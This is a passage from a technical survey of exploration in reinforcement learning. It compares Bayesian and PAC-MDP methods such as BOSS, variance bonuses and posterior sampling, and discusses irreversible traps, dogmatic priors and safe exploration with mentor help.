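4. When some state-action pair reaches its B-th visit, mark it as known and start again from step 1.

The agent plans as if it could choose, in each state, which of the K models is true. On a combination lock, an action at the first stage may advance the agent in one model and lead to a dead end in another, and the reverse may hold for an action at the second stage. The merged plan uses the more favourable model at each stage, so its value in any state is at least as high as in the best single model.

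The PAC-MDP proof technique also requires this value to be at least as high as the true optimal value. For a given state, let P be the probability that an MDP drawn from the belief has an optimal value at least as high as the true MDP's. If P is at least δ₁/2, the probability that all K samples have optimal values below the true one is at most (1 − δ₁/2)^K. This is at most δ₁/2 when K is about (1/δ₁) · ln(1/δ₁), up to a constant.

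P is smaller than δ₁/2 only if the true MDP is among the best δ₁/2 of the belief, and in that case the samples may well all fall short. Since the true MDP is itself a draw from the prior, after any history it is distributed according to the belief, so the probability of this case is also at most δ₁/2. The total failure probability is therefore at most δ₁. Treating the true MDP as a draw from the prior requires the prior to be correct. With a false prior, the true MDP could easily be better than almost everything the agent believes possible.

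BOSS must be optimistic in all S states at each of up to SA resamplings, so δ₁ has to be δ/(S²A). With five states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the proof requires K to be about 15,000, but by symmetry about 1,000 is enough. Given the history, the true MDP and the K samples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the probability that the true MDP has the strictly highest value in a given state is at most 1/(K + 1). Asmuth and colleagues mostly used K = 5 in their experiments, which gives a bound of one in six.

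The other parameter, B, depends on how fast the belief concentrates. After B tries of a pair, nearly all of the belief must lie on next-state distributions whose total error is at most ε(1−γ)², which is 1/4,000 for γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. Strehl and colleagues' theorem then gives a bound of order

SAB/(ε(1−γ)²)

on the number of poor steps, leaving out logarithms. In the five-state example this is 40,000 × B. R-MAX has the same formula with its own number of tries, about 80 million, in place of B. The benefit of the prior in this bound comes entirely from reducing B.

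For an uninformative Dirichlet prior, Asmuth and colleagues report a guarantee similar to R-MAX's. They also derive a more general bound from how fast beliefs concentrate. If errors shrink at the usual statistical rate, as one over the square root of the number of tries, this bound is of order S²A²/(ε³δ(1−γ)⁶). In the example with δ = 0.05, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ steps. This is forty times the R-MAX bound, mostly because it grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of the logarithm of 1/δ. Using a prior therefore doesn't improve the guarantee unless the prior contains information that speeds up learning.

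### A bonus based on the belief's variance

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, obtain optimism from a bonus instead of from samples. Their agent plans with the mean MDP and adds

bonus(s, a) = (1/√ρ) · [ σ_R + (γS/(1−γ)) · √(Σ σ²_P(s′)) ]

to each reward. Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the mean reward, and σ²_P(s′) is the variance of its belief about the probability of moving to s′. The sum runs over next states, and ρ is a small failure probability, δ/(2S²A²).

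These variances measure the agent's ignorance, which can be small even when outcomes are very random. After a million tosses of a fair coin, an agent still can't predict the next toss, but its belief about the probability of heads has almost no variance.

The bonus comes from Chebyshev's inequality. A random variable with standard deviation σ differs from its mean by at least η with probability at most σ²/η². A Bayesian agent treats each true transition probability as a random variable whose mean is the corresponding estimate in the mean MDP. That estimate is therefore wrong by 1/√ρ standard deviations or more with probability at most ρ. The factor γS/(1−γ) converts errors in the transition probabilities into the largest error in value they could cause.

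With an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, the square root in the bonus becomes

√( Σ P(s′)(1 − P(s′)) / (n + 1) ) ≤ 1/√(n + 1)

where P(s′) is the mean probability of s′ and n is the total count. The bonus thus shrinks at the same rate as in MBIE-EB, and Sorg and colleagues describe their method as effectively a Bayesian derivation of that algorithm. BEB can use the faster 1/n rate with the same prior because it has to match only the Bayes-optimal policy.

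Chebyshev's inequality applies to any belief with a finite variance, but it is much weaker than Hoeffding's. For a Dirichlet prior, the proof requires on the order of S⁴A²/(δε²(1−γ)⁶) tries per state-action pair. In the five-state example this is 3.2 × 10¹⁴, compared with 8 × 10⁷ for R-MAX.

An informative prior can more than make up for this. Suppose the agent knows that its environment is deterministic but not where each action leads or what reward it gives. After one try of an action in a state, the variance and the bonus are both zero, so one sample per state-action pair is enough. The bound for five states and two actions is about 40,000 steps, compared with 3.2 × 10¹² for R-MAX. In the earlier example with two slot machines, an agent with the variance bonus plays the worthless machine once, while R-MAX plays it 62,500 times.

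If the prior links different parts of the environment, one observation can also remove uncertainty about state-action pairs the agent has never tried. The proof assumes only that experience with one pair never increases the number of tries another pair needs. Sorg and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many such priors but don't prove that it holds.

### Results on the five-state chain

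Both papers tested their algorithms on Strens's chain, where an agent must give up a small immediate reward to reach a larger one. The totals below correspond to rewards of 10 and 2, ten times the values given earlier. They cover the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, and the optimal policy would earn 3,677.

| Algorithm | No shared structure | One slip probability per action | One shared slip probability |
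|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |
| 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,651 | 3,657 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | 3,648 | 3,650 |

Each average has a standard error of 20 to 50, so the differences between the three bonuses are too small to show that any of them is better. With one shared slip probability, all six algorithms are within one percent of the optimum. Without shared structure, the bonus algorithms earn about 400 more than BOSS or the mean MDP, which is well beyond what chance would explain. BEETLE does worst in that case because its compressed value function can't handle so many unknown parameters.

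However, the comparison favours the bonuses, because Sorg and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each bonus separately in every column, whereas BOSS ran with K = 5 and B = 10 throughout. The set-up also affects the results. In Araya-López and colleagues' experiment, planning with the mean MDP without shared structure earned the equivalent of only 2,300, so two versions of the same simple method differ by more than most of the algorithms in this table.

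Count-based bonuses can't reflect what an agent infers about one place from observing another. The chain is too easy to reveal this weakness, but in Hunt the Wumpus, a game where the agent must deduce where dangers lie, the variance bonus did much better than either count-based bonus.

A designer may know that some states behave alike but not which ones. Asmuth and colleagues gave BOSS a prior over ways of grouping states, so that it could learn the groups and the transition probabilities together. In a 6 × 6 marble maze, where the walls around a position determine how the marble moves, BOSS with K = 10 and B = 10 behaved almost optimally nearly from the start. R-MAX, which had no information about groups, needed 50 to 250 trials. The prior also limited how far the marble could move in one step, which let the agent ignore long detours once it had found a good route. However, BOSS was computationally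 slow, taking about ten seconds to draw one model.

### Posterior sampling

An agent can also draw a single MDP from its belief and act as if it were the true one. William Thompson proposed this idea in 1933 for choosing between two treatments, and Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) named the method PSRL and gave its first regret bound. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a new MDP, computes the optimal policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends.

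The agent thus chooses each policy with the probability, under its belief, that the policy is optimal. It needs no bonus and solves only one ordinary MDP per episode. Keeping the same sample for a whole episode matters when a reward is many steps away. Asmuth and colleagues warn that an agent that resamples too often can "thrash", switching between exploration plans without completing any. Strens's version earned 3,158 on the unstructured chain, between the scores of the mean MDP and the bonus methods.

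Osband and colleagues measured performance by Bayesian regret:

BayesRegret(K) = ∫ Regret_M(K) db₀(M)

where K is now the number of episodes and Regret_M(K) is the expected regret in the MDP M. Their proof uses the same symmetry as the proof for BOSS. At the start of every episode, the true MDP M and the sampled MDP M′ have the same distribution given the history, so their optimal values are equal on average. If π is the optimal policy for the sample, the expected regret of the episode is therefore

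E[ V∗ in M − V^π in M ] = E[ V^π in M′ − V^π in M ]

The left side contains the value of an optimal policy the agent doesn't know, while the right side contains only the value of the policy the agent follows, computed in two different models. If the two models give different returns, the agent learns from what happens in the states it visits, and the models converge there.

The same two slot machines illustrate the exchange when each episode is a single pull. The left machine pays 0.5, and the right one is equally likely to pay 1 or 0.

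| True right machine | Sampled right machine | Agent plays | Actual regret | Sampled value minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | Pays 1 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 1 | Pays 0 | Left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pays 0 | Pays 1 | Right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pays 0 | Pays 0 | Left | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ in individual cases, but both average 0.25. Posterior sampling needs only this equality on average, so it doesn't have to construct confidence intervals, whereas optimistic algorithms need an overestimate in every run for a similar step. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that, for bandits, the Bayesian regret bound for posterior sampling holds for every valid choice of confidence intervals at once, while the bound for an optimistic algorithm depends on the intervals its designer chose.

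Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 in simulations of 10,000 steps. In RiverSwim, with a reset every 20 steps, PSRL's total regret was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2. In random MDPs with ten states and five actions, it was 10,400, compared with 59,200. PSRL had no bonus to tune, and its guarantee applied to the algorithm as they ran it, at least in the random MDPs, which they drew from the agent's prior. The guarantee doesn't cover the RiverSwim result, because RiverSwim was built by hand and not drawn from the prior.

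### Why posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal

Osband and colleagues note that PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. In the slot machine example, over a long series of pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the right machine immediately and loses 0.5 half the time, so its Bayesian regret is 0.25. PSRL plays the left machine half the time until it tries the right one. If the right machine pays 1, PSRL wastes one pull on average before it finds out. If the right machine pays 0, PSRL makes one losing pull. The average loss is 0.5 in both cases, so its Bayesian regret is 0.5, twice that of the Bayes-optimal agent.

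The loss can be much larger when the best way to learn is an action that no optimal policy would use. Suppose exactly one of 100 machines gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, while a lever gives a reward of i/1,000 if machine i is the winner. One pull of the lever identifies the winner. But in every MDP the agent could sample, playing the winning machine is better than pulling the lever, so posterior sampling never pulls the lever. It tries the machines one by one and makes about 50 losing plays on average, while the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the lever once and loses less than 1 unit of reward.

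Posterior sampling avoids a problem with the Bayes-optimal agent, which can permanently stop trying an arm. If the known arm has an expected reward of 0.6 and the unknown arm, which has a uniform prior, has failed once, the success probability sampled for the unknown arm exceeds 0.6 in 16 percent of draws. This probability stays the same until the agent tries the arm again, so the agent will eventually try it, no matter how many failures it has seen.

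The same persistence makes the posterior-sampling agent fail the PAC-MDP test. Suppose the unknown arm gives a reward half the time, and each episode is one pull. Every pull of that arm loses 0.1 in expectation, so with ε = 0.05 the episode is poor. The agent's belief always leaves some probability that the arm is better, so the agent keeps returning to it, though more and more rarely. The number of poor episodes grows roughly with the logarithm of time, without limit. The Bayes-optimal agent can fail for the opposite reason, by abandoning a good arm forever.

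### How small is the Bayesian regret?

With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, Osband and colleagues' bound is of order S√(AH³K), apart from logarithms, for any prior. Later analyses improved the dependence on S but needed extra assumptions, for example that the prior treats every state-action pair independently. In September 2026, Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed these assumptions. They prove that unmodified PSRL has Bayesian regret of order

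√(SAH³K) + S²AH²

apart from logarithms, for any prior, even one that links all the rewards and transitions. The first term matches the best possible worst-case rate when transition probabilities can differ between the steps of an episode. For the hardest priors, no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With five states, two actions and H = 20, the first term is about 280,000 after a million episodes, or 1.4 percent of the largest possible loss. The second term is 20,000, which makes the bound uninformative for at least the first 1,000 episodes.

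The proof is difficult because the agent computes the values of next states from the same sample that supplies the transition probabilities, so errors in the two are connected. Covering every possible value function at once would add a factor of √S. Goo and Hong instead compare both the sampled and the true probabilities with the observed frequencies, using each model's own value function. The factor √S then appears only in an error term involving the difference between the two value functions. They show that the variance of this difference is small when the regret and the model errors are small, which keeps the factor out of the leading term.

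Without episodes, the agent needs another rule for when to resample. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, let it draw a new MDP with probability 1−γ at each step and plan with the discount factor γ. For a run of T steps with S states and A actions, they set γ = 1 − √(SA/T). With five states and two actions, the agent would keep each sample for about 316 steps on average in a million-step run. Their Bayesian regret bound is of order τS√(AT), where τ is an upper bound on the time needed to estimate the optimal policy's average reward accurately. The prior must contain only environments where the agent can't get permanently stuck in a worse region. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) extends regret bounds for posterior sampling to continuous, unbounded state spaces.

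### Guarantees for every environment

A worst-case regret bound is also a Bayesian one, as *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out, because an average can't exceed the maximum. A Bayesian bound doesn't imply a worst-case one, because if a group of MDPs has prior probability q, the bound limits the average regret within that group only to 1/q times the overall bound. In the example above, the limit for a group with a prior probability of one in a thousand is 280 million after a million episodes, which has no effect because no agent can lose more than 20 million.

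Osband and colleagues use this argument to show that, within any group of MDPs with positive prior probability, PSRL's regret almost certainly becomes small relative to T^α as T grows, for any α above 1/2. The result doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it doesn't cover individual MDPs under a continuous prior, since each has probability zero. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a Bayesian bound therefore allows for hard MDPs in which PSRL learns slowly.

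Researchers have obtained worst-case bounds by restoring optimism to posterior sampling. Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia did this in 2017, with a method that needs a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to S. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, reduced this to logarithmic growth. Their algorithm, OPSRL, draws several next-state distributions for each pair and plans with the most favourable one, much like BOSS. With high probability, its regret in every MDP is of order √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with √K.

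OPSRL's guarantee can't depend on the true MDP being a typical draw from the belief, so the algorithm widens the belief. It divides all counts by a constant κ and starts each state-action pair with imagined transitions to an extra state that gives more reward than any real state. For five states, two actions, H = 20, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the formulas in the theorem require about 276 samples per pair and a κ above 100. After 1,000 visits to a pair, the agent therefore samples from a distribution about as wide as an ordinary belief after fewer than ten visits. The belief is now a way to generate optimism and no longer represents what the agent should think is likely. In a grid world with 100 states, Tiapkin and colleagues found that OPSRL performed about as well as PSRL and better than UCBVI, though they averaged over only four runs.

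*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) uses no model of the environment. The agent keeps a normal distribution for the value of each action and samples from it. The agent's regret bound is H times the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

PSRL itself, with one sample and an unwidened belief, still had no worst-case regret bound in October 2026, according to Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*. They attribute part of the weakness to the policy PSRL uses to explore. A policy that is optimal for the sample may collect information slowly, as in the lever example.

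Their variant uses the sample only to decide when to explore. If the sample's optimal policy is also optimal for the observed averages, the agent exploits. Otherwise it follows a separate exploration policy for the episode. The designer fixes this policy in advance, and it must have some chance of trying every state-action pair. In any MDP with a single optimal policy where every state is reachable, the regret grows only with the logarithm of K, even if the true MDP wasn't drawn from the prior. The rate depends on how much reward an exploration episode gives up and how well it distinguishes the true MDP from others with a different optimal policy. In experiments, the variant greatly outperformed PSRL when Boone and colleagues gave it the right exploration policy. But the regret bound also includes a term that is constant in K and grows exponentially with the number of states, so the guarantee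 may become useful only after a very long time.

A prior is easier to combine with a worst-case guarantee when only the final policy matters, and not the reward lost while exploring. In *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, Kone and Jamieson (2026) let an agent explore until it is confident enough to recommend a policy, and use its belief only to direct that exploration. The agent repeatedly samples MDPs from a widened belief until it finds one in which its current best policy isn't optimal, then explores to test that alternative. As δ goes to zero, the number of episodes it needs approaches the lowest possible for the MDP it is in.

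## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone or the prior is wrong?

An agent that tries a bad slot machine loses one payment and can then go back to the other machine. But some actions lead into a trap, a part of the environment that the agent can't leave and where it earns little whatever it does. A single exploratory action can therefore lose the agent more reward than all its other mistakes together.

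### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, so taking it forever is worth 10. The agent has never tried the other action, which permanently locks the agent into a reward of either 1 per step, worth 20, or 0.

If the agent gives the bad outcome a probability of p, the untried action is worth 20(1 − p), so a Bayes-optimal agent takes it only if p is below 0.5. The information gained would be worth nothing because the agent could no longer act on it. If the agent could return to the safe action after one bad step, the untried action would be worth 20(1 − p) + 9.5p, and the agent would try it unless p were above 0.95.

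R-MAX always takes the untried action eventually, because it values that action at 20, the highest possible value, and the safe action at no more than 19.5 once it knows the safe action's reward. If the outcome is bad, the agent receives no reward from then on, yet the PAC-MDP criterion counts only one poor step, because every policy inside the trap has value zero and is therefore optimal there. If R-MAX takes the safe action for a while first, the steps shortly before the switch also count as poor, because the agent's expected reward is already too low. With ε = 0.1, there are at most 90 poor steps in total.

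Any other PAC-MDP agent would do the same. If the untried action would have led to a good outcome, an agent that never takes it keeps making poor choices forever. A PAC-MDP agent must therefore take the action with probability at least 1−δ in the good environment. The two environments look identical until the agent takes the action, so it also takes it with probability at least 1−δ in the bad one. With δ = 0.05, every PAC-MDP agent ends up in the trap in at least 95 percent of runs, no matter how good the designer's reasons for expecting a trap.

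*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the two outcomes Heaven and Hell, and criticises measures that count an agent in Hell as successful.

The Bayesian criterion does count the loss, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. At p = 0.49, the untried action is worth 10.2, so the agent accepts a 49 percent chance of losing all future reward to raise its expected return by 2 percent. The designer can make the agent more cautious by changing the rewards. If the trap gives a reward of −30 per step instead of 0, the agent takes the untried action only if p is below 1.6 percent. R-MAX would still take it, because it values an untried action using only the highest possible reward.

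No learning rule can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes without outside knowledge. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two mirrored environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step and action b leads to a trap. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no basis for choosing between the actions, so every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of them.

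### One life in the Wumpus cave

Sorg and colleagues tested several exploration methods on a problem based on the old computer game Hunt the Wumpus, in which the agent has useful prior knowledge and can die. The agent starts in a corner of a 4 × 4 cave. The wumpus, a monster, is in one of the other 15 squares and eats anyone who enters. Each square also has a 20 percent chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but can't tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow, which flies the whole length of the cave. Hitting the wumpus gives a reward of 1, missing ends the episode with a reward of 0, and every other step gives a reward of −0.01.

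Sorg and colleagues drew a new cave from a prior for every episode, and each agent had one life per cave. Every agent started with this true prior and updated its belief correctly. The agents differed only in how they planned. The table shows the average reward over 500 episodes.

| Method | Reward per episode |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| 1/n bonus | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | 0.291 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 0.266 |
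| BOSS | 0.183 |

With 500 episodes, each average is typically off by about 0.02. The variance bonus's lead is therefore real, but the differences between the three methods below it could be due to chance.

BOSS turns and fires its arrow immediately. It plans as if it could choose which of its sampled models is true, and here each model is a complete cave. This test used 20 samples, so the probability that at least one has the wumpus in any given line of fire is almost 99 percent. The merged plan assumes that cave, so it predicts the full reward of 1 for shooting. Searching for a stench first would reduce the reward by 0.01 per step and add nothing, because the plan already treats the wumpus's location as known. In reality, an arrow shot along a wall from the corner passes through 3 of the 15 possible squares and hits 20 percent of the time, which is consistent with the score of 0.183. A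 miss would do little harm in an environment where the agent could correct its belief and try again, but here it has only one arrow.

The mean MDP agent does slightly better. It walks in a straight line until it detects a breeze, then usually fires towards the largest unexplored area. The count-based bonuses hardly change this behaviour, because their best coefficient was 0.012, just above the penalty for a step. With a much larger coefficient, the 1/√n agent spends most of its time on safe but useless actions such as turning in circles. Turning in a new square earns a bonus because the agent hasn't done it there before, even though it is already certain of the result. That certainty makes the variance bonus zero for such an action.

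However, the variance bonus itself adds a large reward for stepping into a square that may contain a pit, because the outcome is uncertain. The agent avoids most such steps only because its plan also accounts for the chance of dying and losing the reward for the wumpus. It sometimes keeps locating pits after it has found the wumpus. The good result also depends on a prior that was exactly right and on a coefficient that Sorg and colleagues tuned for this task.

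### When the prior is false

A false prior does much more harm when there is a trap. Suppose an agent believes the untried action has a 10 percent chance of being bad, while in fact 90 percent of such actions are bad. If it tries the action, it expects a return of 18 but gets 2 on average, when the safe action would have given it 10. If it could go back after one bad step, it would lose only 0.5 in each bad environment because of the same false belief.

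Even without traps, a confident false prior can slow learning. Kolter and Ng ran BEB on the five-state chain with priors of different strengths. Some priors were uniform over the five next states, and others used the true transition probabilities. Weak priors made little difference, but a strong misspecified prior lowered the agent's reward. Their strongest uniform prior was equivalent to 25 imagined transitions for each state-action pair. Every action in the chain can lead to only two states, so after 25 real tries the agent would still give 30 percent probability to impossible outcomes. The imagined transitions also count as experience in BEB's bonus. With β = 2.5, the bonus for an untried pair would start at about 0.1 instead of 2.5, so the agent would explore less when its model was least accurate.

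BOSS's guarantee also depends on a correct prior. Asmuth and colleagues argue that a Bayesian method needs some such assumption to have any advantage over a worst-case method. This seems right, since an agent that stops exploring early because of its prior must do badly in some environment that is unlikely under that prior.

In the chain, more data would eventually outweigh the false prior. That remedy works only if the agent continues to collect the relevant data.

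### A prior that forbids exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that no amount of the agent's own experience can correct. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. These include environments with memory and changing rules, so the class is far larger than that of finite MDPs, but a prior this broad is not necessarily harmless.

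The construction starts with any computable policy π, for example "always do nothing", and any prior of this kind. Let ξ be the prediction one gets by averaging over that prior. Leike and Hutter then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Their new prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

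The weights needn't add up to 1, because only their ratio matters. The agent therefore assigns probability 1/(1+ε) to ν and ε/(1+ε) to ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive probability, since ξ contains them all.

Values are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has value 1. Deviating from π has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The expected value of following π is the value ξ predicts for it. As long as that is more than ε, following π is the only Bayes-optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, the agent keeps following π even if it expects only slightly more than 1 percent of the maximum reward.

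While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so its belief never improves. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine. This is like the example with the safe and the untried action, except that every departure from π is now an untried action with a large p.

In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm that gives some reward. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and a policy π gets every third one right, the agent follows π and scores 1/3, although random guessing would score 1/2. All of these agents are optimal by the Bayesian criterion. Leike and Hutter conclude that the criterion is relative to the prior, since for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some prior of this kind makes it nearly optimal.

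Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. AIXI's prior usually favours environments with short programs, and program length depends on the programming language. One could require a short translator between the chosen language and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard language, and the requirement wouldn't exclude dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, running standard-language programs in the dogmatic language takes only 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is also short if π is simple.

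The result also has limits. If the agent cares only about the next reward, threats of future punishment have no effect, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences. If the prior contains only ergodic MDPs, in which every state remains reachable from every other, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimal one, provided the agent's effective horizon grows without bound.

### Why trying everything is fatal

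An agent could escape a dogmatic prior by exploring regardless of what its prior recommends. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the consequences of this in dangerous environments. It studies asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every computable environment the value of the agent's policy approaches the optimal value with probability 1. Both values are measured from the agent's current situation, as in the PAC-MDP criterion.

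They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or eventually lose the ability to make it happen. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action forever in any situation that recurs. Suppose an agent eventually stops trying one of them. There is a computable environment identical to the true one except that the next try would bring the maximum reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out. The agent would stay below the optimal value in that environment forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. But if some course of action has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 5,000 tries is below 1 percent, and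 its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, including those whose rules change after many tries.
- The true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. An agent that had found such a heaven could stop exploring.
- Opportunities for destruction recur without end, in situations that a computer program could recognise, and the chance of destruction stays above some fixed level.

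According to Cohen and colleagues, all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time explore in this way even without the No Heaven assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling, which samples from the agent's belief.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to PAC-MDP agents, because the rules of a finite MDP don't change and an agent can stop trying an action after enough samples. But collecting those samples may destroy the agent. In the earlier five-state example, R-MAX's formula required about 80 million tries of each state-action pair. If each try of one pair had a one in ten million chance of destroying the agent, the agent would have about a 0.03 percent chance of surviving all 80 million.

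The word "incapacitated" also needs care, because an agent can lose the ability to destroy itself either by becoming helpless or by having its designers remove the hazard. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, the same inability would mean a huge loss of capacity.

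Given this result, they consider it reasonable that a Bayes-optimal agent sometimes stops exploring because the risk no longer seems worth taking, even though it may then never find a better action.

Leike and Hutter had similar doubts about forced exploration. BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian agent to make it asymptotically optimal on average, but the agent then has to take actions that are very likely, according to its posterior, to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

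### Assumptions that remove the danger

Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, either because it can get from any state to any other or because the environment resets it after each episode. These assumptions hold in a simulator and in many games, but a robotic car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. People can sometimes make the assumptions hold. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents keep the environment nearly safe to explore by allowing the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck.

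Another approach is to give the agent safety knowledge in advance. Plaut and colleagues cite work in which the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, and other work in which it starts with a policy guaranteed to be safe and is periodically reset. This requires the designer to already know what the agent was supposed to learn by exploring.

One method in Cohen and colleagues' review of safe exploration restricts the agent to actions that it can probably undo. In the example with the safe and the untried action, such an agent never takes the untried one, because it cannot go back from either outcome. Even if the bad outcome had a probability of only 1 percent, the agent would choose the safe action's 10 over an expected 19.8. Reversibility is different from safety, because requiring it rules out permanent good outcomes as well as permanent bad ones.

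### Asking for help

An agent that can't explore safely on its own may be able to learn from a knowledgeable advisor. Kosoy lets the agent hand over any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal one.

Suppose such an advisor takes the untried action at least 10 percent of the time if the outcome is good and never if it is bad. An agent that starts with p = 0.5 can let the advisor act. If the outcome is good, the advisor takes the untried action after at most nine safe steps on average, and the agent reaches the good outcome. If the advisor takes the safe action 44 times in a row, the probability of a good outcome falls below 1 percent, and the agent can keep taking the safe action.

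Kosoy builds this into posterior sampling. The agent takes the action that its sampled environment recommends only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it asks the advisor. With an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the regret is of order 1,000 and the number of requests of order 10, ignoring constants. However, the constants grow quickly with the number of candidate environments, N. The regret bound contains a factor of N^1.5, so with 100 candidates the bound is uninformative until the effective horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps.

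Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in all computable environments. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that reduces reward by 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed over control on about 7 percent of steps. Mentee is safe only while exploring. Cohen and colleagues warn that it could still destroy itself while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

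Access to a mentor doesn't by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score an agent by its probability of getting through an entire run without a catastrophe. They prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, an agent can bring both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking toward zero as the run gets longer.

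The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in MDPs with infinitely many states and no resets. Before acting, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor. Regret is the difference in total reward between the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven loses almost the maximum. Both the regret and the number of requests after T steps are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps and one dimension, that is about 32,000 requests, ignoring constants. With ten dimensions it is more than 500,000, so the agent asks on about half of all steps.

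Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem. They would also like agents to learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, without a mentor. For example, a person who has had serious food poisoning is more careful with food afterwards, but the researchers' model doesn't capture this kind of learning.

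## Which criterion do today's learning agents come close to meeting?

Most of the agents discussed so far keep a table of visit counts or an exact belief over a limited set of environments. Large neural networks do neither, so the proofs behind the two criteria don't cover them. Designers of deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, still often add exploration bonuses like those of the PAC-MDP algorithms. When designers train a network with memory on many different tasks, they approximately maximise the Bayesian objective. Researchers have found that in very small problems, such networks match the Bayes-optimal policy nearly exactly.

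### Bonuses where states rarely repeat

MBIE-EB's bonus of β/√n works only if states recur. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, so an agent that learns from images may never see the same state twice. The visit counts n then stay near zero everywhere, and the bonus no longer guides exploration.

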